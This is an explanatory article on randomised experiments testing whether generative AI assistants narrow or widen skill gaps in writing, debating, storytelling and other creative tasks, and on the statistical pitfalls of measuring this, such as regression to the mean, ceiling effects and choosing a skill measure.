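# Does generative AI narrow or widen skill gaps in creative work? What randomised experiments show and how to design them

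## The question, and what earlier studies of AI and skill found

Generative AI assistants such as ChatGPT produce text, images or music from requests in ordinary language. People use them to write stories, draft advertisements, draw illustrations and think up products. Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments on how these assistants affect the quality of people's work. In some, they have compared the gains of people who were already good at the task with those of people who were not.

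Suppose a beginner and an experienced writer enter the same short-story competition. Working alone, the beginner would get an average score of 40 out of 100 from readers and the experienced writer 70. The 30-point difference is the skill gap, which is the difference in average quality between the work of more skilled and less skilled people on the same task. Now suppose both writers use the same AI assistant. The beginner might get a sound plot and clean prose from it and finish close behind the experienced writer, which would narrow the gap. But the experienced writer is better at telling good sentences from weak ones and might gain far more from the assistant, which would widen the gap.

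Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, note that machinery sometimes evened out differences in physical strength and sometimes magnified them. They also cite evidence that computers increased inequality between people with more and less education but reduced it between people of higher and lower cognitive ability. Whether even a single technology narrows or widens gaps can therefore depend on which skill is considered.

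Generative AI could plausibly narrow skill gaps or widen them. A text assistant runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of writing to predict the next word. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, point out that such a model learns how to write a tactful refusal or a convincing sales pitch from examples of people doing the job well and badly, not from explicit rules, and so may absorb some of what sets the best performers apart. The tool could then pass their habits on to everyone else. But users still have to tell the assistant what to do and judge the result, and skilled people are presumably better at both.

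Good creative work is both novel and useful. Novelty is how unusual a work is, and usefulness is how well it serves its purpose, which for a story may be to move or amuse its readers. A competent retelling of a stock plot can be useful without being novel. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, call usefulness "effectiveness" and note that raters may understand all these terms differently. An AI assistant can change novelty and usefulness separately, so a skill gap might close on one and remain on the other.

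### What random assignment does

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is an unreliable way to measure its effect, because the two groups usually differed to begin with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a software company that gave an AI tool to some of its customer-support staff. Those staff resolved 2.5 customer problems an hour with the tool, while colleagues who never got it resolved 1.7. But the staff who got the tool had already been resolving 2.0 an hour without it, so more than a third of the apparent benefit existed before the tool arrived.

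Random assignment removes this problem by letting chance decide who gets access to AI. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in talent, effort and everything else, including traits nobody measured. Any later difference in their average results, beyond what chance would produce, is the average change caused by access to AI, called the treatment effect.

Experimenters can randomly assign access to AI, but not skill. They therefore measure skill first and then randomise access among both skilled and less skilled people, which gives a treatment effect for each group. The interaction effect is the effect for skilled people minus the effect for less skilled people. If it is negative, AI has narrowed the gap.

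Random assignment determines who has access to the tool, but people with access may not use it. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, ran an experiment with customer-service agents at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Among agents with access, the weakest fifth used the AI's suggestions in 39 per cent of their chats and the strongest fifth in 18 per cent. Comparing users with non-users within this group would bring back the selection bias that randomisation had removed. The safe comparison is between everyone who was offered the tool and everyone who was not.

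### Three rules, three answers

Arithmetic shows why nobody can settle the question by reasoning alone. The two writers score 40 and 70 unaided, and the assistant could work by any one of three simple rules.

| What the AI does | Beginner | Experienced writer | Gap | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no access) | 40 | 70 | 30 | – |
| Guarantees a score of at least 60 | 60 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
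| Adds 20 per cent to everyone's score | 48 | 84 | 36 | 11 |
| Adds 10 points to everyone's score | 50 | 80 | 30 | 10 |

The guaranteed minimum describes a tool whose output people can hand in unedited. They use the AI's version if they would have done worse on their own, and ignore it otherwise. A multiplier describes a tool that amplifies each person's own ability, for instance by letting a writer try ten openings in the time that one used to take. A fixed addition might come from a spelling checker that removes about the same number of errors from every text.

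Writing a story or an advertisement takes several skills. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2026) built a mathematical model in which people either do each part of a job themselves or delegate it to a technology. In many of the cases they examined, inequality first falls as the technology improves and then rises again.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose a story's score is the quality of its idea times the quality of its execution, with no upper limit. A beginner with 8 for ideas and 5 for execution scores 40, and an experienced writer with 10 and 7 scores 70. An AI that executes at level 7 lifts the beginner to 56 and leaves the experienced writer at 70, so the gap falls from 30 to 14. If the AI executes at level 20, both writers benefit from delegating execution to it. They then score 160 and 200, and the gap grows to 40 because better execution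 multiplies the difference in their ideas. A result from a weak 2023 model may therefore not hold for a strong one, even on the same task with the same people.

### Studies that found a narrower gap

Most of the early evidence comes from office work, and most of it suggests that AI narrows skill gaps. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 support agents who answered technical questions from small businesses by chat. The agents' tool used a model from OpenAI's GPT family and was introduced mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, so it is very old by the field's standards. It suggested replies that the agent could send, edit or ignore, and its makers had trained it on past conversations, labelling those of top performers. Agents with the tool resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The gain was about 30 per cent for less skilled and less experienced agents,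 while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Managers decided who got the tool and when, except in a small randomised pilot. The economists therefore compared the change in each agent's record after getting the tool with the change among agents still waiting for it, which provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

Ni and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which Alibaba gave an assistant built on its own Qwen models to about half of 5,940 recently hired customer-service agents for four weeks in early 2024. Access raised customer ratings of the weakest fifth of agents by 0.81 points on a five-point scale and lowered those of the strongest fifth by 0.28. With the tool, the strongest agents seem to have spent more time in other chats and kept their customers waiting.

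Part of the gain behind the 0.81 estimate may be regression to the mean. When people are ranked on a single month's ratings, some land at the bottom through bad luck, and their ratings tend to rise the next month whatever happens. We would therefore expect some improvement among bottom-fifth agents without the assistant. But the average rating of bottom-fifth agents with the assistant rose from 2.18 to 2.98, which is almost exactly the estimated effect and implies that those without it did not improve.

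Writing is closer to creative work. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals in early 2023, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two short writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first task, a random half got access to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing who had used AI. Access to ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40 per cent and raised quality by 18 per cent. The grade on the first task also predicted the grade on the second less well among people with access (a correlation of 0.14) than among those without it (0.41). A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none.

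This looks a lot like the guaranteed minimum. People with low first grades gained one to two points on a seven-point scale, and people with high ones kept their grade and saved about ten minutes. Most participants submitted ChatGPT's text with few or no changes, and their submissions scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output that the graders also saw. The beginners' higher grades therefore reflect ChatGPT's writing more than their own skill. Noy and Zhang describe the tasks as calling for "relatively generic writing", which is what ChatGPT did best.

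In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 in an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. The 18 tasks included writing memos to a chief executive and marketing slogans, according to *When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024). Consultants who had started in the lower half improved the quality of their work by about 43 per cent, and those in the upper half by 17 per cent. These percentages apply to different starting scores, so the difference between them exaggerates how much the gap narrowed. For example, scores of 40 and 70 would rise to 57 and 82, reducing the gap from 30 points to 25. On a task beyond what GPT-4 could do well, access to it made the consultants' performance worse.

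All these studies compare people within one occupation, where hiring has already filtered out most of the variation between people. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, instead recruited 1,174 Argentine adults outside firms in the autumn of 2025. About half of them got an assistant built on GPT-4.1. Everyone answered an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business's problem and proposing a remedy. GPT-5-mini graded the answers, and human graders who checked a tenth of them largely agreed with its grades.

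Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, here among less educated people working without AI.) AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834. This cut the gap by about three quarters, to 0.139. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. Both groups relied on the assistant about equally, but the more educated group gave it more detailed instructions, which may explain why some of the gap remained.

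All participants then answered a few questions about the same business problem without the assistant. The less educated group kept a small part of its gain. It trailed the more educated group by 0.200 standard deviations, compared with 0.300 among people who had never had the AI, but the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

### Studies that did not

Roldán-Monés found the opposite in a debating competition. In spring 2023, 142 students at two Spanish universities debated public policy one-on-one. After a first round without AI, a random half received 20 minutes of training and used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to prepare for the remaining rounds, while the others had ordinary internet access. Three expert judges who did not know about the experiment scored a recording of each debate. Students on merit scholarships scored 11.8 per cent higher with ChatGPT. The rest scored 1.5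 per cent higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

After adjusting for first-round scores and background, scholarship holders without ChatGPT did no better than the other students (30.2 points out of 50 against 30.5). So the AI opened a gap where there had been almost none, and the gap was between students of different academic ability, which is not the same as debating skill. Only about one student in seven held a scholarship, some twenty people across the two groups, so a few unusually good performances could shift the result. When Roldán-Monés split the students by their first-round scores instead, the upper half again gained and the lower half did not, but the paper gives the size of that gain as 0.47 standard deviations in one place and 0.8 in another.

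Roldán-Monés's explanation is still plausible. In a written task, a weak performer can copy the AI's answer and do at least as well as the AI. A debater has to choose among the arguments on the screen, remember them and use them against an opponent who may say anything. The judges' marks on each criterion fit this explanation. Scholarship holders improved on four of the five criteria, including the credibility of their evidence and their rebuttals, while the other students improved only in how clearly they presented their position. A field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, which Cruces and colleagues also discuss, found a similar pattern in running a small business, where there is also little to copy and paste. An adviser built on GPT-4 helped entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well and hurt those whose businesses were not.

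In *No Great Equalizer*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023) found that ChatGPT helped people with and without a degree about equally, and professionals about as much as others, so it neither narrowed nor widened the gaps between these groups. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 British adults who had ChatGPT accounts, encouraged a random half to use whichever version their account offered, and told the other half not to use it. Participants improved a rude and misspelt email, judged which of two essays on a universal basic income was more persuasive, and answered questions about a difficult text. GPT-4 graded the results. ChatGPT raised scores by between 0.41 and 0.92 standard deviations, depending on the task, and younger people gained more than older ones.

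This conflicts with the Argentine result less than it seems to. On two of the three British tasks, graduates working without AI were not reliably better than anyone else, so there was little gap for AI to close. Cruces and colleagues, by contrast, had deliberately designed a task on which education would matter. The difficult text is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI narrows skill gaps, because graduates had a clear lead on it and ChatGPT left that lead roughly unchanged.

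The essay-judging task is the most relevant of the three to creative work, because participants knew that it had no right answer. ChatGPT helped least on this task, and grades varied more, relative to the group's average, among people with ChatGPT than among people without it. On the other two tasks, this relative variation was slightly lower with ChatGPT, but average grades rose so much that the spread in points must have grown. Whether the gap narrowed on those two tasks therefore depends on whether it is measured relative to the average or in points.

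The office studies provide decent evidence that AI narrows the gap when its output is better than what a less skilled person would produce and that person can use it more or less unchanged. They give much less reason to expect narrowing when people have to select, adapt or perform. Only the Argentine experiment used a model from 2025 or later.

### From office work to creative work

Holzner and colleagues pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants to estimate the average effect of AI on creative tasks. The studies used models ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People working with AI produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative than the work of people without it. This is a modest gain. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person with AI would do better than about 61 per cent of people without it. Work produced by AI alone was about as creative as work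 produced by people alone.

None of this shows whether the gap narrowed. In the table above, the guaranteed minimum, the multiplier and the fixed addition raise the average by 10, 11 and 10 points, so a researcher who saw only the averages could hardly tell them apart, but they leave gaps of 10, 36 and 30 points. Similarly, an average gain of 0.27 might mean that beginners improved a lot and experts not at all, or the reverse. Finding out requires separate results for people of different skill levels, from experiments that measured skill before anyone used the AI.

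The office studies also cannot simply replace such experiments. The email to the Argentine boss had a correct diagnosis that a grader could award points for finding, but the quality of a short story depends on what an audience makes of it, and audiences disagree. Even for press releases and work emails, the professionals who graded for Noy and Zhang agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.44 between their grades for the same text, and there is no obvious reason to expect more agreement among readers of fiction. When judges differ that much, an experiment can easily miss a real change in the skill gap or find one that is only noise.

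Novelty is a further difficulty because it depends on what other people make. A support agent's helpful reply still helps the customer when a thousand colleagues send the same one, but a story loses most of what made it worth reading when its twist ending turns up in a thousand other entries. Holzner and colleagues found that ideas from people using AI were 0.86 standard deviations less varied than ideas from people without it, a difference about three times the size of the gain in creativity. If many beginners use the same assistant for their plots, the minimum score it guarantees them may fall as more of them use it. A story that earns 60 when one entrant submits it might earn 50 when the judges have already read two versions of it.

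## What counts as a narrower gap

An experiment that randomises access to AI among skilled and less skilled people produces four averages. Suppose that less skilled writers score 40 without AI and 50 with it, while skilled writers score 70 and 82. The skill gap is then 30 points without AI and 32 points with it, so AI has widened it by 2 points. The treatment effects lead to the same number: skilled writers gained 12 points and less skilled writers 10. The two routes always agree, because they add and subtract the same four averages in a different order:

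(82 − 50) − (70 − 40) = (82 − 70) − (50 − 40) = 2

The change in the skill gap is therefore the interaction effect.

Researchers usually estimate it with a regression, which finds the equation that best fits everyone's individual scores:

score = a + b × AI + c × skilled + d × (AI × skilled)

"AI" is 1 for people with access and 0 for everyone else, and "skilled" is 1 for skilled people and 0 for everyone else. Their product is 1 only for skilled people with access. In the example, a is 40, the average for less skilled writers without AI. The treatment effect for less skilled writers, b, is 10, the gap without AI, c, is 30, and the interaction effect, d, is 2. The four numbers add up to 82, the average for skilled writers with AI. In this equation, b is the effect of AI on less skilled writers only, though readers often mistake it for the average effect.

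Skill can also be measured in the equation as a score instead of a yes-or-no label. The coefficient d is then the difference that access to AI makes to the slope between skill and performance. Noy and Zhang report in the March 2023 working paper on their ChatGPT experiment that each extra point on the first writing task was associated with 0.49 extra points on the second among people without access, and 0.25 among people with it. So d is about −0.24, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.41 to −0.08. Two people who scored two points apart on the first task would, on average, score about one point apart on the second without ChatGPT and half a point apart with it.

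### Four measures that can disagree

By a narrower gap, people may mean that the difference between two group averages is smaller, that all the scores lie closer together, that a person's past work no longer predicts how well they will do, or that beginners now produce some of the very best work. Even in a group of six writers, one of these can happen without another. Both of the imaginary assistants below halve the skill gap.

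| | Less skilled writers | Skilled writers | Gap | Standard deviation of all six | Correlation with unaided score | Best work by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30, 40, 50 | 60, 70, 80 | 30 | 17.1 | – | Skilled writer |
| Assistant A | 55, 60, 65 | 70, 75, 80 | 15 | 8.5 | 1.00 | Skilled writer |
| Assistant B | 35, 45, 100 | 60, 75, 90 | 15 | 23.2 | 0.68 | Less skilled writer |

Assistant A moves every writer halfway towards 80. The scores bunch together, but the order of the writers stays the same, so their unaided scores still predict their AI-assisted scores perfectly. Assistant B helps one of the less skilled writers enormously and the others little or not at all. The group averages move closer together, but the scores overall spread out.

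The right measure depends on who is using it. A magazine that prints one story out of a thousand needs to know about the best work, and group averages are a poor guide to that. An editor who commissions writers based on their old work needs to know whether those who were better before are still better. The spread of all scores is the easiest to compute because it doesn't require measuring skill, but it also includes differences unrelated to skill, including chance differences between raters.

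### Points, ratios and ceilings

In the opening example, the gap grew from 30 points to 32 but shrank when measured as a ratio. Skilled writers scored 1.75 times as much as less skilled writers without AI (70 / 40) and 1.64 times as much with it (82 / 50). A researcher who took logarithms of the scores before running the regression would be testing the ratio and would get a negative d.

Ratios make sense for quantities with a real zero, such as copies sold, but ratings have no such zero. A scale from 1 to 7 could just as well run from 0 to 6, and relabelling it that way turns ratings of 2 and 4, a ratio of 2, into ratings of 1 and 3, a ratio of 3. The difference stays at 2 points, which is a good reason to prefer differences to ratios. Comparing differences still assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is worth as much as the step from 6 to 7, which would be hard to verify for short stories. A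 finding that the gap narrowed depends less on this assumption when the less skilled improve and the skilled get worse, as happened with customer ratings at Alibaba. The gap then narrows on any scale that keeps the works in the same order, provided the less skilled don't overtake the skilled.

Many papers report gaps in standard deviations, which is harmless if they divide by the same standard deviation throughout. Dividing the gap in each condition by that condition's own standard deviation can hide a real change. Among the six writers, the gap between skilled and less skilled writers is 30 / 17.1 without AI and 15 / 8.5 with Assistant A. Both are about 1.8 standard deviations, even though every less skilled writer has moved closer to every skilled one.

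The maximum score on a rating scale can also make a skill gap seem to narrow when it hasn't. Suppose an AI assistant improves everyone's stories by the equivalent of two points on a seven-point scale. A beginner goes from 3 to 5, but an expert who started at 6 can only reach 7, so the gap seems to fall from three points to two. The problem starts well before average ratings reach 7, because a rater who gave an expert's first story a 7 cannot score a better one higher.

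Stroke researchers have argued for years about the same problem, in which a test's maximum score hides improvement among people who started high. In *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) simulated patients who all recovered by the same amount on a movement test with a maximum of 66. The scores of patients who started high clustered near the maximum, so the worst-affected patients appeared to recover most. The paper also discusses a real group of mostly mild cases in which more than half of the patients reached the maximum. Researchers studying AI can check for this problem by counting how many ratings of skilled people working without AI are already at the top of the scale.

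### Why the lowest scorers seem to gain most

The most common mistake in this field is to give people one task without AI and another with AI, then correlate each person's gain with their starting score. That correlation would be negative even if nobody had used AI, so a strongly negative one doesn't prove that AI helps the weakest most.

The reason is regression to the mean. Someone's score on one story, like a month's customer ratings at Alibaba, is partly luck, since it depends on whether the topic suited them, whether they were having a good day and how generous the raters were. The lowest scorers will therefore usually do better on a second story, and the top scorers worse.

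A short calculation gives the size of the resulting correlation. Let x be the first score and y the second, so the gain is y − x. Suppose that x and y have the same standard deviation s and correlation r, and that AI plays no part.

- The covariance of the gain with x, which measures how far the two move together, is rs² − s², or −(1 − r)s².
- The standard deviation of the gain is s√(2(1 − r)).
- A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, which here gives −√((1 − r) / 2).

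If scores on two unaided attempts are equally spread and correlate at 0.43, the correlation between gain and starting score is about −0.53. If the scores are uncorrelated, it is about −0.71. Zero is therefore the wrong value to test such a correlation against. Goldsmith and colleagues give a more general formula that allows for unequal spreads, as does *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019).

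The same problem arose in medicine, where many trials of blood-pressure drugs found that patients with the highest initial pressure improved most. Researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, the pattern disappeared under more appropriate analysis.

Regression to the mean works in both directions, so it need not bring scores closer together. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) illustrates this with the heights and weights of a sample of women. A woman two standard deviations taller than average is likely to be only 0.82 standard deviations heavier than average, and a woman two standard deviations heavier is likely to be only 0.82 standard deviations taller. This pattern is not evidence that either measurement reduces the spread of the other. Similarly, most of the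 people who scored highest on the second story had done less well on the first, and the overall spread need not change.

### Children's stories and student essays

A recent experiment with children shows how much of an apparent narrowing can come from this source. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?*, asked 40 Chinese schoolchildren aged 7 to 12 to make up two stories. For one, the children drew and made notes on paper storyboards. For the other, they used a program that suggested keywords from GPT-3.5 and turned their text into pictures with Stable Diffusion, both now old models. The order was random, and 38 children finished both stories. Five experts who did not know which stories had involved AI rated them from 1 to 5 on creativity, richness, coherence and narrative structure.

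The correlation between a child's storyboard score and that child's gain with AI was −0.730. Each child made only one story without AI, so its score was used both to measure skill and to calculate the gain. We therefore don't know how strongly two storyboard scores from the same child would have correlated. If they were uncorrelated, skill and gain would have had a correlation of −0.71 even without AI. If they had a correlation of 0.43, the correlation between skill and gain would have been −0.53. With only 38 children, the margin of error around −0.730 runs from roughly −0.54 to −0.85, so this correlation is weak evidence that AI narrowed the gap.

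The study's most striking result has the same weakness. Fan and colleagues split the children into a lower and an upper half by their storyboard scores. The gap between the halves fell from 1.028 points to 0.170 with AI, or by 83.5 per cent. But if children's scores on two storyboard stories correlated at 0.43, the gap would have fallen to about 0.44, or by 57 per cent, on a second storyboard story without AI. Fan and colleagues warn against reading the 83.5 per cent as the effect of their program.

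They also report that the weakest third of children gained 0.81 points on average while the strongest third lost 0.29, and suggest that the program held strong storytellers back. The average child gained about 0.27 points, so the weakest third beat the average by 0.54 and the strongest third fell short of it by 0.56. Regression to the mean would produce this symmetry. The girl with the highest storyboard score, 4.65, dropped to 3.30 with AI. She had asked in frustration whether she could type her own keywords, which is decent evidence that the program annoyed her. But the top scorer out of 38 is also the child most likely to score lower the next time, with or without AI.

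Fan and colleagues knew that regression to the mean could explain the negative correlation, and they ran checks. The correlation appeared both among children who used AI first and among those who used it second, but regression to the mean would produce it in both groups. It also remained, at a median of −0.629, when some raters' scores measured the starting level and other raters' scores measured the gain. Separating the raters prevents one harsh rater from creating the correlation, but a child's bad day could still contribute to it, because every rater judged the same story.

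For the third check, they predicted AI scores from storyboard scores and got a slope of 0.241, taking a slope of 1 to mean no compression. But a second storyboard story would also have given a slope below 1. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (Fontanari and Santos, 2025) shows that if the treatment affects everyone equally, the slope equals the repeatability of the measurement. Repeatability is the share of the variation in first scores that comes from lasting differences between individuals. The upper margin of error for the slope is 0.451, so the result points to narrowing only if the repeatability of a single storyboard story is higher than that. It might well be, but two scores per child are not enough to tell.

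There is still some evidence of a narrower gap. The variance of the storyboard scores (the square of their standard deviation) was 2.12 times that of the AI scores, and regression to the mean does not reduce the spread. Goldsmith and colleagues recommend looking at this ratio. They also describe an older test by the statistician P. D. Oldham, which correlates the gain with the average of the two scores instead of the first score. That correlation is zero whenever both sets of scores have the same spread, however noisy they are. The figures published by Fan and colleagues give a correlation of about −0.38, and chance alone would produce one that large about one time in fifty.

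The scores seem to have moved closer together, but AI may not be the reason. One girl drew elaborate pictures for her paper storyboard and told a story of only 81 Chinese characters, compared with 476 when she used the program. If drawing took time and attention away from some children's stories but not others', part of the wider spread in scores with paper storyboards reflected drawing rather than storytelling. A tool without AI that let children skip the drawing might have had the same effect.

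In Fan and colleagues' study, children who rated their own writing ability lower gained more with AI (a correlation of −0.342, p = 0.036). The researchers treat this result as secondary, but it may be the most useful clue, because the self-ratings are not part of the gain. A storyboard story that was worse than usual by chance therefore can't create the correlation by itself. Self-ratings measure confidence as well as skill, though, and the researchers examined many correlations, so this one is only a hint that the gap narrowed.

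*Data for the project "From digital divide to equity-enhancing diffusion"* (Forster, Kee and Li, 2025) comes from an experiment with a similar design, in which 170 students each wrote one essay with ChatGPT and one without. Software scored the writing. Students generally wrote better with ChatGPT, and the less skilled gained more. The skilled did not seem to use it in more sophisticated ways. Again, nobody wrote two essays without AI. Automatic scoring removes disagreement between raters, but a bad day or an unfamiliar topic can still lower a student's score. If the unaided essay also determined who counted as less skilled, some of their larger gain is regression to the mean. The finding about how students used ChatGPT is less vulnerable to this problem. Anyone with the data can also compare the spread of scores with and without ChatGPT.

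### When skill still predicts the result

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the gap did not narrow because people who did well without AI also do well with it. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, first-task grades clearly predicted second-task grades among people with ChatGPT, with a slope of 0.25, almost four times its standard error. But the slope without ChatGPT was 0.49, so the gap had halved. With the imaginary Assistant A, the gap also halved, even though unaided scores perfectly predicted AI-assisted scores.

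Fan and colleagues come close to this mistake when they discuss separate aspects of the stories. Children's scores for coherence and narrative structure with AI still correlated with their storyboard scores, while their scores for creativity and richness did not, and the researchers infer that AI was less effective at evening out structure. That may be right, but it depends on how strongly two storyboard stories by the same child would correlate. If that correlation were 0.8 for coherence, a correlation of 0.4 with AI would be a large drop. If it were close to zero for creativity, there would be little correlation with AI even if AI had no effect.

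*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2024) has the same problem. In the study, 285 students wrote one story unaided and another the next day with ChatGPT 3.5. Students with higher scores on a test of verbal creativity wrote better stories on the first day, but the test no longer predicted quality on the second. Because no group wrote unaided on both days, the study can't show that ChatGPT made verbal creativity irrelevant. The link may not even have weakened, since a statistically significant result on one day and an insignificant one on the next may not differ significantly from each other.

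The study randomly assigned students to three ways of working with ChatGPT, so it could compare them. Among students who worked with ChatGPT at every stage, each extra minute spent on the first story went with 0.70 extra minutes on the second. Among those who planned the story themselves and let ChatGPT draft and edit it, each extra minute on the first story went with no extra time on the second. Both groups had written an unaided story the day before and were equally subject to regression to the mean, so it can't explain the difference between them. The way people use AI therefore seems to affect how much differences in speed persist.

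### A control group and a separate baseline

The most direct remedy is a control group that does the task twice without AI. Suppose the scores of writers' two unaided stories correlate at 0.5, and a researcher splits the writers into a lower and an upper half by their first score.

| | First story, no AI | Second story, no AI | Second story, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 40 | 47.5 | 57.5 |
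| Upper half | 70 | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| Gap | 30 | 15 | 10 |

The middle column shows that the gap would have shrunk by 15 points without AI. AI therefore cut it by only 5 points, but a researcher without that column would report 20. Noy and Zhang had a control group, although 10 to 20 per cent of its members used ChatGPT anyway, which probably makes the narrowing look smaller than it was. At least one experiment with illustrators also had a control group, as did the Alibaba trial that Ni and colleagues reported.

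With a randomised control group, analysing final scores or gains leads to the same result, as long as the regression includes the starting score. Clifton and Clifton show that switching from final scores to gains only lowers the coefficient on the starting score by 1. This happens both with and without AI, so the difference between the two slopes, which is the interaction effect, stays the same.

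The other remedy is a separate baseline, a piece of work used only to measure skill. Each child in the storytelling study could have told one storyboard story as the baseline, then another storyboard story and an AI story in random order. Luck on the first story would have affected which half a child was placed in, but not the gain between the other two. This design needs no control group, but it requires more work from every participant.

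A single baseline story is a noisy measure of skill. Some writers will be placed in the wrong half, which makes the gap look smaller than it is both with and without AI. The interaction effect, measured in points, also shrinks, so a real narrowing is harder to detect. The proportional change in the gap is less affected, because in a simple model the noise shrinks both gaps by the same factor. Noy and Zhang's finding that ChatGPT halved the gap would therefore hold even if first-task grades measured skill poorly.

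Correcting for regression to the mean afterwards is a poor substitute for either remedy. In simulations, Fontanari and Santos found that one popular correction gives biased answers and that another is unbiased in theory, but its estimates vary too much to be very useful in small or medium-sized samples. They recommend comparing the uncorrected slope with the slope that repeatability alone would produce. That still requires an estimate of repeatability, which can only come from people who have done the task more than once under the same conditions.

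## How skill is measured, and why it changes the answer

A separate baseline deals with luck, but an experimenter still has to decide which skill to measure. Researchers can sort writers by a story written without AI, a short creativity test, self-ratings, training or occupation, or a test of general ability. These measures often rank the same person differently. A good novelist may do badly on a reasoning test, and a brilliant engineer may never have written a story. If AI helps one of them more than the other, the choice of measure can determine whether the gap seems to narrow or widen.

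### Unaided work, occupation and self-ratings

The most direct measure of skill is an attempt at the same task without AI. It draws on every skill the task requires, including ones the researcher didn't think of, and it measures the gap on the same scale as the final result. Apart from the luck involved in a single piece, its main weakness is that it combines many skills into one score. If AI narrows the gap between people who wrote good and bad stories unaided, we still don't know whether it made up for weak plots, clumsy prose or a poor grasp of the instructions.

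Performance on one creative task may be a poor measure of skill at another. ASCD's *Why You Shouldn't Trust Creativity Tests* describes studies in which experts rated people's work on several tasks. Doing well on one task did not predict doing well on another, even for tasks as similar as writing poems and short stories. These results probably overstate how separate the skills are, because a single piece of work is a noisy measure of skill. Suppose that ability in poetry and ability in fiction correlate at 0.5, and that luck accounts for half the variation in the ratings of each. The ratings would then correlate at only 0.25, which a small study could easily miss.

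Other evidence is more favourable to creativity tests. *The Role of Semantic Associations as a Metacognitive Cue* cites several studies in which people's results on the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a bucket, correlated moderately to strongly with their real-world achievements in the arts and sciences. But these results may not extend to visual skill. In *Back to the Basics*, people made abstract paintings in a laboratory, and the findings suggest that creativity in visual art can be separated from verbal creativity and general intelligence. A word-based test would therefore be a risky baseline for an experiment with illustrators.

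Training and occupation reflect years of practice that no half-hour test could capture, and they don't change if someone has a bad day. But people with the same job title vary a lot in skill, and people in different jobs also differ in age, pay and attitudes to AI. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* describes an experiment at the company IG, where people from three occupations planned articles. AI brought the occupations level, with technical specialists averaging 4.05 out of 5, marketing specialists 4.18 and web analysts, the experts in this comparison, 4.12. But similar averages can hide large differences between individuals in each occupation, which AI may not have changed.

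Self-ratings are the easiest measure to collect and, like training, don't depend on how one story turned out. But a beginner who compares herself with her friends and a professional who compares himself with prize-winners may both answer "6 out of 10". Writing with AI can also make people more confident, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes, so researchers should collect self-ratings before anyone gets access to it. Confidence may also affect how much people use AI. If confident writers use it less, the gap between them and unconfident writers will narrow even if AI helps all its users equally.

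### Ten unrelated words

The Divergent Association Task is a creativity test that takes most people about a minute and a half. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, asked 8,914 people to name ten nouns as different from each other as possible in all their meanings and uses. The rules exclude names and technical terms. Software scores the first seven valid words, so a few spelling mistakes do no harm.

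To measure how far apart two words are, the software uses GloVe, a model that represents each word as a long list of numbers. It derives these numbers from the company that words keep across billions of web pages. "Cat" and "dog" appear in similar contexts and get similar lists, while the list for "thimble" is quite different. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Seven words form 21 pairs, and the score is the average distance multiplied by 100:

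score = 100 × (sum of the 21 distances) / 21

Someone who wrote the same word seven times would score 0. The theoretical maximum is 200, but most scores fall between 65 and 90. Olson and colleagues give three examples:

| Words | Score |
|---|---|
| arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg, body | 50 |
| bag, bee, burger, feast, office, shoes, tree | 78 |
| hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin | 95 |

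The test is fairly consistent, with scores correlating at 0.73 when fifty people took it twice, two weeks apart. A person's score also doesn't depend on who else takes part, as it does on tests that give points for answers nobody else thought of. It is less certain that the test measures creativity. In two groups of Australian students, scores correlated at 0.32 with originality on the Alternative Uses Task, so each test accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. The correlation was higher, at 0.50, among 57 students who had followed the instructions closely and used no special strategy, such as naming objects around them.

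Most obviously, the Divergent Association Task does not measure usefulness. A program that picked nouns at random could get an excellent score without producing anything worth reading. The test also leaves out plot, style, editing and comic timing. According to *About the task* on its website, it "measures only a sliver of the complex process of creativity".

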